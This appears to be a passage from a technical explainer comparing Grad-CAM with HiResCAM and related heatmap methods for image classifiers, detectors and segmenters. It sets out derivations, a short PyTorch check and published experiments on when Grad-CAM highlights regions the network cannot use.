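This was hardly a concern for Jiang and colleagues, who designed LayerCAM to locate objects more precisely. The last layer's grid is coarse, so they combine maps from several layers, including early ones with fine grids. They tested the combined maps on finding and outlining objects, which for the reasons given earlier cannot show whether a map is faithful. LayerCAM is nevertheless better known than HiResCAM. In July 2025, Omae and Takahashi counted 811 citations for LayerCAM, 174 for HiResCAM and 31,032 for Grad-CAM.

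Weighting each cell by its own gradient brings the gradients' noise into the heatmap at those earlier layers. *Poly-CAM* (2022) also combines several layers but avoids gradients for this reason. Averaging would smooth away some of the noise, which is perhaps the best argument for Grad-CAM's step 3. That argument doesn't apply at the last layer of a network with one fully connected layer, because the gradients there are the weights that produced the score.

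## Which networks make the two methods identical, and which separate them

On many widely used classifiers, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap. Step 3 of Grad-CAM replaces each channel's gradients with their mean, which changes nothing if the gradients within each channel are already equal. Whether they are equal depends on how the network computes a class score from its last feature maps.

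### Average pooling followed by one linear layer

With a bias added, the class score in CAM's architecture is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right).$$

1. Each activation $A^k_{ij}$ appears once in this formula, divided by $Z$ and multiplied by $w^c_k$. Its gradient is therefore $\partial s_c / \partial A^k_{ij} = w^c_k / Z$, which does not depend on $i$ or $j$.
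2. Grad-CAM averages $Z$ copies of this number and gets the same number back. Its map before the ReLU is $\frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$.
3. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which is also $w^c_k / Z$, so its map is the same.
4. The CAM map is $\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$, which is $Z$ times as large at every cell. If all three maps then go through the same ReLU and rescaling, the factor $Z$ disappears and the finished maps are identical.

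The pooling discards position before the linear layer, so the layer cannot treat a feature at the top left differently from the same feature at the bottom right.

Draelos and Carin give this proof and name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as families of networks with this architecture. On the final feature maps of an ordinary ResNet, Grad-CAM produces the same map as HiResCAM, so HiResCAM's guarantee for a linear head applies to it. Switching to HiResCAM, as the title of their paper advises, would not change the heatmap in this case.

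Because of this equality, Draelos and Carin also had to build special networks for their experiments. They took the convolutional layers of a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and replaced the pooling with a new 512-channel convolutional layer and a fully connected layer that has a separate weight for every position. They explain that keeping the pooling would have left no difference to compare. The differences they measured therefore come from networks whose final layers differ from those of a standard ResNet or DenseNet.

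Qiu's chest X-ray networks have CAM's architecture, yet Grad-CAM scored slightly below CAM on them. Based on the proof, one possible cause is Grad-CAM's ReLU, which sets all negative cells to zero, creating ties that can lower a rank correlation. Another is that a program may take the two maps from slightly different points in the network.

The proof doesn't require the features to come from convolutions. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025) classifies microscope slides cut into many tiles, using either a convolutional network or a transformer. Both are followed by average pooling and a linear classifier so that CAM will work. The positions here are tiles instead of grid cells, and the proof's four steps still apply.

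The weights can even be fixed in advance. In the network of *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026), each class has its own set of final feature maps, and the class score is their average over maps and positions. The paper proves that the Grad-CAM map for a class is the average of that class's feature maps. The network computes the feature maps for every class when it makes a prediction, so Grad-CAM needs no backward pass.

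### More layers after the pooling

Many classifiers have extra layers between the pooling and the score. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are equal when a single linear layer follows the pooling, but the equality also holds beyond that case. The following derivation extends their proof.

Write $a^k$ for the mean of channel $k$, and let the rest of the head be any differentiable function $h$ of those means, so that $s_c = h(a^1, \dots, a^K)$. By the chain rule,

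$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial a^k} \cdot \frac{\partial a^k}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z} \frac{\partial h}{\partial a^k}.$$

The right-hand side again has no $i$ or $j$. The gradient may change from picture to picture because $h$ can be nonlinear, but within one picture it is the same at every position of a channel. Averaging therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, and the two methods give the same map. CAM can't be included in this comparison because it needs a single linear layer.

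With a nonlinear head, the heatmaps no longer break the score down exactly. Suppose there is one channel with activations of 4, 4, 0 and 0, and the head subtracts 1.5 from the mean and applies a ReLU. The mean is 2 and the score is 0.5. The gradient is 1/4 everywhere, so both methods give the first two cells 1 each. But setting either of these cells to zero lowers the mean to 1 and the score to 0, a drop of only 0.5, and setting both to zero lowers the score by the same amount. Both methods overstate the two cells equally, so switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM would not help.

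Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, happened to test this case. They converted malicious programs into images and trained a network to sort them into 17 families. The network was MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, followed by average pooling, a 256-unit ReLU layer and a final layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean difference between the two heatmaps was 0.00000004 and the largest was 0.0000003.

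Rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic produces differences this small. Bhavikatti and Stamp instead attribute them to HiResCAM redistributing attention on a finer scale, and they credit the near-equality to the small size of the last feature map, which has 7 by 7 cells. According to the derivation, the methods agree because the pooling makes the gradients equal, which it would do on a feature map of any size. Bhavikatti and Stamp were right to use only Grad-CAM for the rest of their measurements, but their explanation wrongly implies that the methods will agree on any network with a small final feature map.

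*Attribution Through the Decoder* has a cleaner comparison, because it includes a network without average pooling. Its networks estimate the time of day from a photograph of a plant. They output two numbers, the sine and cosine of an angle on a clock face, each passed through a squashing function (tanh). The gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM was at most 0.002 hours of predicted time for three convolutional networks with average pooling, and 0.359 hours for a vision transformer. The transformer computes its output from one extra vector, the class token, instead of averaging over positions. The class token draws on different parts of the picture to different degrees, so the gradients vary from place to place. When the paper explained the predicted angle instead of the sum of the two outputs, the transformer's gap grew to 0.725 hours and the other three gaps rounded to zero.

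LayerCAM differs from Grad-CAM even on the pooled networks because it applies an extra ReLU to the gradients. The two methods' results differed by about 3 hours on the same three convolutional networks.

### The maps must come from directly before the pooling

Both derivations concern the feature maps that enter the pooling, which often differ from the output of the last convolutional layer. In a ResNet, a batch normalization, the addition of the block's input and a ReLU come between the last convolution and the pooling. In a DenseNet, a batch normalization and a ReLU come between the last dense block and the pooling. If a program takes the feature maps directly from the last convolution, the head that follows them therefore includes these steps.

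A ReLU between the explained layer and the average pooling passes the gradient through at cells with positive values and blocks it at the others. For example, suppose a channel has values of 4, 2, −6 and −2 before the ReLU and a class weight of −4. After the ReLU the values are 4, 2, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.5, so the channel lowers the class score by 6. The gradients before the ReLU are −1, −1, 0 and 0.

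HiResCAM gives −4, −2, 0 and 0, which are the cells' contributions to the score. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by −0.5 and gets −2, −1, 3 and 1. The third cell is the brightest in Grad-CAM's finished map, although the ReLU set it to zero, so it had no effect on the score. Taking the feature maps after the ReLU removes the problem.

Batch normalization has a smaller effect. In a trained network, it multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another, so the gradients stay equal across positions and Grad-CAM still matches HiResCAM. Both differ from CAM by the same amount in every cell, because the CAM map includes the added number and theirs do not. This difference can change which cells the ReLU sets to zero. Other kinds of normalization compute a mean and a spread from the image itself, sometimes separately at each position. The gradients then generally vary across positions,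 and Grad-CAM no longer matches HiResCAM.

### Heads that treat positions differently

The two methods differ on VGG-16 because its flattened head gives each position its own weights, and the ReLUs between its fully connected layers make the gradients also depend on the image.

Before flattening, VGG-16 also shrinks each 14 by 14 grid to 7 by 7 by max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each two-by-two block. The other three cells in the block get a gradient of zero, so at least 147 of the 196 gradients in each channel are zero. Grad-CAM averages all 196 gradients and applies the result to every cell.

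The two methods can differ on classifiers with global max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each feature map. If a channel has activations of 4, 3, 0 and 0 and a weight of 1, the score is 4. HiResCAM gives 4, 0, 0 and 0, while Grad-CAM gives 1, 0.75, 0 and 0, so the second cell appears at three quarters of full brightness. HiResCAM is closer to what the network passed on, but it isn't exact either, because setting the first cell to zero would lower the score by only 1, to 3. A head that uses average and max pooling side by side also makes the gradients unequal, even on a ResNet body.

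Whether the two methods are identical depends on the layer as well as the network. For a ResNet, Draelos and Carin's equality holds only at the end of the convolutional layers. At an earlier layer, the gradients pass through the remaining convolutions, whose ReLUs are on in some places and off in others. Cells at the edge of the grid also feed into fewer later cells than those in the middle. The gradients therefore vary from cell to cell, and the equality no longer holds when a user moves Grad-CAM to an earlier layer to get a finer grid.

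### When the question is about one region of a segmentation

So far the output has been a score for the whole picture, but a segmentation network outputs a class score for every pixel, and a user may want to know why it labelled one region as "bird". Selvaraju and colleagues noted early on that Grad-CAM can explain any differentiable output, not only a class score. Seg-Grad-CAM applies this idea by adding the scores within the chosen region and running Grad-CAM on the sum.

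Averaging is especially harmful here because the choice of region affects the heatmap through the gradient. Suppose the network computes the score at each position from the features at that position alone, using the same weights everywhere: $Y_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$. If the region contains $m$ cells, the gradient is $w_k$ inside it and zero outside, so its mean over the map's $Z$ cells is $m w_k / Z$. This mean depends on the region's size but not its location, and rescaling the heatmap then removes the effect of size. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same heatmap for every region the user could choose.

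For instance, if one bird's cell has a score of 3 and another's has a score of 2, the Grad-CAM map for the second bird is brightest on the first. The HiResCAM map is 2 at the second bird and zero everywhere else.

In this simple case, HiResCAM's map is correct but gives the user no new information, since it repeats the region. Real segmentation networks mix information from neighbouring positions, and researchers compute the map at a deeper layer, where it can show how much of the surroundings the network used.

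Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau adapted HiResCAM to this task in *Seg-XRes-CAM*. They divide the gradient grid into windows and replace the gradients in each window with their mean or maximum. They then enlarge the result to the original grid size and multiply it by the activations. One-cell windows give HiResCAM, and a single window covering the whole grid gives Grad-CAM if the mean is used. A user can therefore choose an intermediate amount of averaging by changing the window size.

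They tried the method on photographs and abdominal CT scans with three networks, one of which had a transformer encoder. In their examples, they explained the networks' output for a point on one of several cars, one of two birds, and regions of a stomach and a liver. The Seg-Grad-CAM maps gave little indication of which region was being explained, while the new maps concentrated near it.

A map that stays near the chosen region could look more sensible without being more faithful to the model, so Hasany and colleagues also compared Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM with RISE, a method that uses no gradients. RISE covers the picture with random masks (2,000 per explanation here) and records how well the network still segments the region. Its maps looked more like those of Seg-XRes-CAM than those of Seg-Grad-CAM. This is useful independent support for Seg-XRes-CAM, but they judged the agreement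 by eye on sample images and did not measure it over a dataset.

In a further check, Hasany and colleagues kept only the highlighted part of the picture and had the network segment the region again. Maps made with the maximum kept more of the picture than maps made with the mean, and the network reproduced its original answer better. In one example, maps made with the mean failed completely. They say that their method's maps are often too fine to show everything the network needs. Larger windows make the maps coarser but somewhat less accurate in location.

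### When the question is about one detected object

Object detectors, which score each box separately, raise the same difficulty. Saha and colleagues encountered it in their example with three boats. Whichever object the user asks about, Grad-CAM also highlights the others of its class.

*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) uses a fix close to HiResCAM. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, after smoothing the gradients with a small blur because gradients at single positions are noisy. The size of the blur depends on the size of the detected object. The method can also explain a coordinate of the box, such as the position of its left edge. In crowded scenes, the maps still leaked onto neighbouring objects, so Zhao and Chan added a training objective to keep the maps of different objects apart. Training with this objective changes the detector, so the cleaner maps explain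 a different model from the original.

Yamauchi and Ishikawa took another route in 2022 with Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM, which keeps Grad-CAM's averaged weight and adds a second factor for position. Yamauchi, in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, gives the formula. In the notation used here, with $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the chosen box's score, it is

$$L(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij} \, S^k_{ij} \right), \qquad S^k_{ij} = \frac{|g^k_{ij}|}{\max_{p,q} |g^k_{pq}|}.$$

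The factor $S$ runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 where the gradient is zero, which removes highlights from places that could not have affected this box. But $S$ depends only on the gradient's size, not its sign. In the four-cell example from earlier, the activations were 4, 2, 1 and 3, the gradients were 2, 0, 0 and −1, and the mean gradient was 0.25. $S$ is then 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the map is 1, 0, 0 and 0.375. The two cells that had no effect are now dark, but the last cell is still highlighted although it lowered the score. A channel whose gradients average to zero also still gets no weight.

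With average pooling, all the gradients in a channel have the same size, so $S$ is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to Grad-CAM.

Yamauchi's newer version, Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++, keeps the factor $S$ but replaces the plain mean with a weighted combination of the positive gradients, as in Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that also has one weight per channel. Yamauchi compared the methods on a standard photograph collection, using a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone.

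| Method | Weights vary by position | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Brightest point in the box | Share of heat in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | 0.201 | 0.650 | 39% | 13% |
| Grad-CAM++ | No | 0.104 | 0.853 | 65% | 15% |
| ODAM | Yes | 0.113 | 0.745 | 92% | 74% |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM | Yes | 0.071 | 0.916 | 91% | 73% |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ | Yes | 0.055 | 0.942 | 98% | 74% |

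The deletion score applies Poolpol and colleagues' removal test to pixels, and the insertion score instead adds pixels in the heatmap's order. The last two columns use the true box around the object.

The three methods whose weights vary by position put about three quarters of their heat in the correct box, while the two with one weight per channel put at most 15% there. Like IoU, this measure helps show whether a map focuses on the target object, but it cannot prove that the map is faithful to the model.

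The deletion and insertion scores are less clear. ODAM is the closest of these methods to HiResCAM, yet Grad-CAM++ beat it on both scores, and Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM, which keeps the averaged weight, also beat it. So keeping the gradients' positions helps to pick out the right object, but channel weighting also matters on pixel-based tests. The averaged weight may be less noisy than gradients at single positions, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The experiment also covers only one detector and doesn't include HiResCAM.

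Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) argue in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* that existing maps for detectors mostly credit pixels one at a time and miss what several pixels contribute together. The changes described above don't address this.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would produce identical maps for the ResNet-50 in this comparison if it were an ordinary classifier. Inside a detector, each score depends mainly on the features in and around one box, so the two methods produce different maps. The same is true of the animal detectors in *On Thin Ice*. The paper explains the class score of a single detection, so its choice of HiResCAM over Grad-CAM can change the map.

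### Measuring how much the gradient varies

The name of a network is therefore an unreliable guide. People replace heads, and programs differ in where they take the feature maps. A direct check is to measure how much the gradient varies across positions within each channel. For channel $k$, compute

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \left( g^k_{ij} - \alpha_k \right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} \left( g^k_{ij} \right)^2},$$

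where $\alpha_k$ is the channel's mean gradient, as in Grad-CAM. This is the share of the channel's squared gradients that averaging removes. It is 0 when all the gradients are equal and 1 when they average to zero. In the four-cell example it is 0.95.

The calculation takes three lines in PyTorch. Here `A` holds the feature maps that the heatmap uses, and `score` is the output to be explained.

```python
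g = torch.autograd.grad(score, A)[0]
mean = g.mean(dim=(-2, -1), keepdim=True)
r = ((g - mean)**2).sum(dim=(-2, -1)) / (g**2).sum(dim=(-2, -1))
```

The network should be in evaluation mode and use 32-bit numbers. A channel whose gradients are all zero gives an undefined result and can be ignored, because it adds nothing to either map. Running the check on a few dozen pictures is worthwhile, because the gradients in a nonlinear head change with the input.

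If every $r_k$ is zero apart from rounding, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree on those pictures, and there is no reason to switch. This happens on every picture when average pooling comes directly after `A`. If such a network gives larger values, the program is probably taking the feature maps from the wrong side of a ReLU.

The value $r_k$ also cannot fall below the share of cells whose gradient is zero. At VGG-16's last convolutional layer, max pooling makes the gradient zero in at least three quarters of the cells, so $r_k$ is at least 0.75 in every channel that has any gradient. For the simple segmentation network, explaining the output at one cell of a 14 by 14 grid gives 0.995.

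A high value means that averaging discards a lot, but the heatmap may still be nearly right. The channel may be inactive where its gradients differ from their mean, or the errors of several channels may cancel. When values are high, the next step is to compute both finished heatmaps for the same pictures and find the largest difference between them. In the four-cell example, that difference is 0.75, at the cell that lowered the score.

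## How often Grad-CAM highlights what a trained network cannot use

Most of the false highlights so far came from invented examples with a few cells and one or two channels. In a trained network with hundreds of channels, the errors may largely cancel, so we need measurements to tell whether Grad-CAM's maps are wrong by enough to matter. Such a measurement needs a correct answer to compare the heatmap with. Draelos and Carin used the contributions, which they could calculate because their networks had linear heads. Taimeskhanov and colleagues stopped a network from using the bottom of the picture, so any highlight there had to be false. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) used grids of four photographs and made each class score depend on only one of the four.

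### Distance from the true contributions

Draelos and Carin trained their altered ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on 7,087 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs with 20 classes such as "person", "sofa" and "train". The training used only labels for whole images, and they tested the networks on another 1,449. For each class in a test image, they took the difference between the heatmap and the contributions at every position, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. This is the L2 distance, which is zero only if the two maps are identical.

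HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction, so this experiment tests only Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes on the ResNet variant, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for airplanes on the DenseNet variant. Airplanes, birds, cats and dogs had the four largest distances on both networks.

Grad-CAM therefore missed the contributions in every class, but it is hard to tell from these numbers by how much. The distance adds up errors from all positions, so interpreting it requires knowing how many positions there are, and the paper doesn't give the size at which Draelos and Carin compared the maps. Suppose they compared finished maps, with values from 0 to 1. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a common input size, the altered ResNet ends in a 6 by 6 grid. A distance of 3.03 would then mean a typical error of about 0.5 per cell, which is very large,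 and 0.63 would mean about 0.1. If they had first enlarged the maps to the size of the picture, 3.03 would mean a typical error of about 0.014 per pixel, which is too small to notice.

People did notice differences, which makes the small grid more likely. Draelos and Carin showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, both heatmaps side by side for 250 random image-class pairs. The workers did not know which method had produced which map. They judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object, or they could answer that the two were alike. Five workers answered each question about each pair, giving 3,750 judgements from 42 people.

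More workers called Grad-CAM's highlight the bigger one in 16 of the 20 classes, the smoother one in all 20, and the one more focused on the object in 18. Classes averaged only 12 or 13 pairs each, so the percentages for single classes are rough, but the overall pattern is clear. The answers about focus can't show which map is faithful, since Draelos and Carin reject human judgements of fit as a test of correctness. They used the answers to describe how averaging changes the look of a map.

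For potted plants the result was the opposite. In 68% of the answers HiResCAM's highlight was judged bigger, and in only 22% Grad-CAM's was. Draelos and Carin show a picture in which Grad-CAM highlights only the plant, while HiResCAM shows that other parts of the scene also raised the score. This is the omission error described earlier, occurring in a trained network. It makes the network look better than it is, and a user who checks whether the heatmap covers the plant would be satisfied.

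### Grad-CAM's maps overlap more with the objects

Draelos and Carin also measured how well each method's maps match outlines of the objects. They reject this as a test of faithfulness, but included it because many programs for outlining objects start from CAM or Grad-CAM maps. They turned each map into a region by keeping everything above a threshold, and chose the best threshold separately for each method, class and network.

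Grad-CAM's mean IoU was slightly higher than HiResCAM's, at 31.8% versus 29.1% on the ResNet variant and 29.4% versus 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. These averages give more weight to classes that appear in more photographs. If every class counts equally, the gap on the ResNet shrinks from 2.7 points to 2.0. HiResCAM had the higher overlap in 5 classes on the ResNet and in 9 on the DenseNet.

Here are some of the classes on the ResNet variant, in order of distance.

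| Class | Grad-CAM's distance from the contributions | Overlap, Grad-CAM | Overlap, HiResCAM | Answers calling Grad-CAM bigger | Answers calling HiResCAM bigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 3.03 | 36.0% | 36.0% | 63% | 14% |
| Bird | 2.69 | 29.4% | 30.9% | 57% | 29% |
| Dog | 2.57 | 38.0% | 38.5% | 71% | 14% |
| Train | 1.56 | 41.5% | 43.0% | 58% | 13% |
| Person | 1.08 | 29.4% | 23.5% | 52% | 36% |
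| Potted plant | 0.64 | 19.5% | 15.0% | 22% | 68% |
| Sofa | 0.63 | 36.3% | 28.3% | 67% | 27% |

The two measures are barely related. Sofas had the smallest distance but the largest difference in overlap, 8 points in Grad-CAM's favour, while airplanes had the largest distance and no difference in overlap. Someone who compared the methods by overlap would conclude that the choice doesn't matter for airplanes, even though Grad-CAM was furthest from the contributions there.

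Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM has higher overlap because it expands its highlights beyond the places the network used. Classifiers often rely on a small, distinctive part of an object, so a map that spreads out from that part will cover more of the object. This explanation fits the workers' answers about size for sofas and people, but not for potted plants, where Grad-CAM had the higher overlap even though most workers considered its highlight smaller. Its overlap may have been higher in that class because it left out the surroundings.

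They also take HiResCAM's low overlap as a sign that their networks made some use of the background, but low overlap doesn't establish this. If a network recognizes cats by their faces, a faithful map will cover a small part of each cat and have a low IoU even though it highlights no background. The share of the highlight that falls outside the outline would be a better measure of background use, and one could calculate it from HiResCAM's signed map.

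### Lung findings that seemed to come from the heart

Draelos and Carin trained a network called AxialNet to find abnormalities in chest CT scans. The scans came from RAD-ChestCT, a collection of 36,316 scans with labels for 83 abnormalities. In their maps for two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlights the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall on the same scan with the same network.

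A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would think the network had relied on the wrong organ, and might reject a sound model. Here Grad-CAM seems to show a flaw that the network doesn't have, whereas in the potted plant example it failed to show a real one.

The CT examples are weak evidence on their own. HiResCAM's maps look right because they highlight where a doctor would look, but Draelos and Carin warn against judging maps that way. Only the proof can show which map is correct, and only if the network's head meets the proof's condition. Draelos and Carin also chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the scans have Grad-CAM maps that would mislead a doctor.

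### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Measuring errors against contributions assumes that contributions are the right standard. Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoided that assumption by using a network whose score cannot depend on part of the image. Any highlight on that part is therefore wrong in both senses of "used".

Their theorem about random networks, introduced earlier, predicts such highlights when the head ignores the lower half of the grid. This is its lower limit on Grad-CAM's average value at each cell after the ReLU:

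$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(i,j)\right] \;\ge\; \frac{K-20}{\sqrt{K}} \,\sqrt{\frac{Z'}{16\pi}} \;\frac{\tau^2}{Z}\, \lVert m_{ij} \rVert .$$

$K$ is the number of filters, $\tau$ is the spread of the random weights, $Z$ and $Z'$ are the numbers of cells before and after pooling, and $\lVert m_{ij} \rVert$ measures the brightness of the image patch behind the cell.

The limit is positive only above 20 filters, but this number comes from the method of proof. The proof first finds an exact expression for the average, which is positive even with a single filter if the patch isn't black, so small networks are not exempt. It then simplifies that expression with Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how far a random quantity strays from its mean, and this step introduces the 20. Taimeskhanov and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an image of a handwritten digit, on which Grad-CAM highlights pixels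 in the half that the random network cannot use.

To find out whether training removes the problem, they trained their masked variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet, keeping the masked weights at zero throughout so that the rest of the network could adapt. The mask reduced accuracy surprisingly little. The network's first answer was correct for 66.5% of the validation pictures, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The correct class was among the first five answers for 87.0%, compared with 90.4%. They say the drop was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle.

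They then made two sets of 100 test pictures. Each picture has two animals of the same class, one in the blind zone (the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 rows) and one above it. For the first set, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. This left a visible seam, so for the second set they prompted the image generator DALL·E 3 for photos of one animal stacked on top of another of its kind, then cropped the results so that most of one animal fell in the blind zone.

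Their measure is the norm of the heatmap within the blind zone divided by the norm of the whole heatmap, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared values. The table gives the mean ratio as a percentage and lists the methods in order of their results on the spliced photographs.

| Method | What weights the activations | Spliced photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
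| Score-CAM | The score when a mask made from the channel covers the picture | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | The drop in score when the channel is zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | The mean gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | The mean gradient, with active cells counting for more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | A weighted combination of the positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | A search for weights that keep the score high on a masked picture | 32.7 | 32.0 |
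| Eigen-CAM | The main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The blind zone covers 24% of the picture, and a map with the same value everywhere would score 49, the square root of that share, so a score of 22.7 doesn't mean that 22.7% of the heat lies in the blind zone. Grad-CAM puts more of its heat in the part that the network can see than a uniform map would. But in a map that scores 22.7, the root-mean-square value in the blind zone is still about 40% of the value in the rest of the picture. A user would see a second highlighted animal, fainter than the first, and would have no reason to doubt that the network had used both.

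Grad-CAM's scores also varied a lot between the spliced photographs, with a standard deviation of 13.4, so some maps were nearly clean and others were much worse than the mean. With 100 pictures, the mean is uncertain by a bit more than one point. Chance may therefore partly explain the order of Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM, but it does not explain why their scores are above zero.

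### The fault goes beyond gradients

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. Ablation-CAM, for example, directly tests how much the network relied on a channel by setting that channel to zero and measuring how far the score falls. Both methods still highlighted the blind zone almost as much as Grad-CAM did.

Suppose a channel responds to fur. Setting the channel to zero lowers the score because the network used the upper animal's fur. Ablation-CAM correctly gives the channel a large weight, but it multiplies the entire feature map by that weight, including the fur in the blind zone. The resulting map can't show that only the upper part of the channel affected the score.

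So the problem that Draelos and Carin trace to gradient averaging is broader than their title suggests. Any method that gives each channel a single weight can make the same mistake, whether or not it gets that weight by averaging. Estimating the weight more carefully won't solve it. Grad-CAM++ and Opti-CAM, two later methods meant to improve on Grad-CAM, did worse in this experiment.

HiResCAM's zeros can also be predicted without an experiment, because the weights from the lower rows are zero, which makes the gradients and the map zero there for every picture. These zeros can't show that HiResCAM is right about the upper part of the picture, because the proof doesn't cover this network, which has three fully connected layers. HiResCAM also leaves 61% of the picture dark, although the part that cannot affect the network's output is only 24%.

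The results also depend on the choice of pictures, and are probably close to a worst case. As explained earlier, the errors of different channels should mostly add up when an unused part of the picture resembles a used part, and here the two parts always showed the same class of animal. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not include a third set of pictures with something unrelated in the blind zone, which would have shown how much of the false highlighting depends on the resemblance.

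### Two photographs of one class, only one of them connected

Rao and colleagues deliberately built the resemblance into their test. They started from the Grid Pointing Game, an existing test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid. The network processes the whole grid, and the heatmap for a class should highlight the photograph that shows it. The score is the share of the positive heat that falls on the correct photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25.

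This game is a flawed test because the network can use the other photographs in the grid. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of the second dog may well raise the score for the first dog's breed. A highlight on the second dog might then correctly show what the network used, but the test would count it as an error.

Rao and colleagues removed the ambiguity with a version they call DiFull, in which each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and then to its own head, so the other three cannot affect its class scores. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. If that class is butterflies, a method that finds everything that looks like a butterfly will highlight both photographs, but only one of them can have influenced the score.

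They drew 4,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and made 1,000 grids. For each grid they explained the scores of the two matching corners, which gave 2,000 heatmaps per method. Their 2022 paper covered two networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and the extended version covers seven, including ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

Here is why Grad-CAM highlights both copies, worked out for a head with average pooling and one linear layer. Let $Z$ be the number of cells in the feature maps of the whole grid, so that each photograph has $Z/4$ of them. The head for the top-left photograph computes

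$$s_c = b_c + \frac{4}{Z} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{top left}} \; \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

1. In the top-left quarter, every gradient in channel $k$ is $4w^c_k/Z$. In the other three quarters, every gradient is zero.
2. The mean over the whole grid is a quarter of the first value, which is $w^c_k/Z$.
3. Grad-CAM applies this mean to all four photographs, so its map is $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$ everywhere, including where the gradients are zero.
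4. The head for the bottom-right photograph has the same class weights, so its gradients have the same mean and its Grad-CAM map is identical.

Suppose one channel responds to butterfly wings, with a class weight of 2 and one cell for each of the four photographs. Its activation is 4 at top left, 5 at bottom right and 0 in the other two. The top-left head gives a score of 8, all from the top-left photograph. The gradient is 2 at top left and 0 elsewhere, so the mean is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by this mean, which gives 2 at top left and 2.5 at bottom right, so the butterfly that could not affect the score appears brighter. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 8 at top left and 0 elsewhere.

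The derivation also limits Grad-CAM's score in this test. Grad-CAM produces the same map for both corners, so the shares of heat on the two corners add up to at most 1. Its average score over the two corners therefore cannot exceed 0.5 on any network with this kind of head, which five of the seven networks have. In the butterfly example, the two scores are 0.44 and 0.56.

The VGG networks have deeper heads, so the channel weights for the two corners will differ somewhat, but each channel still has only one weight. Rao and colleagues report the scores as box plots, without exact figures. They found that, at the last layer, Grad-CAM and the other methods with one weight per channel did worse in DiFull than in the ordinary game. To check that this was not due to a few bad examples, they sorted all the heatmaps by score and averaged them in groups. The averages for Grad-CAM were brightest in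 the two corners with the matching class.

LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately, had near-perfect scores. So did Gradient × Input, which has the same formula as HiResCAM when applied to the last layer. As in the masked network, both methods avoid the disconnected photographs because the gradients there are zero.

Grad-CAM had done well in the ordinary game at the last layer. No class appears twice in that game, so a method that highlights everything resembling the class will usually highlight the right photograph. Such benchmarks can therefore give Grad-CAM a good score without exposing the fault.

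Rao and colleagues admit that DiFull is a constructed setting, unlike ordinary networks. They therefore added DiPart, in which the whole grid goes through the convolutional layers together and only the heads are separate. A head can then pick up information from neighbouring photographs, but only near the border, where the receptive fields of its cells extend into them. The results were very similar, so the false highlights don't depend on processing the photographs separately.

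### What a perfect score in the grid test leaves open

The test can only detect highlights outside the connected photograph. It can't check whether a map is correct within that photograph, so a program that painted only the connected photograph red would score 1. Rao and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

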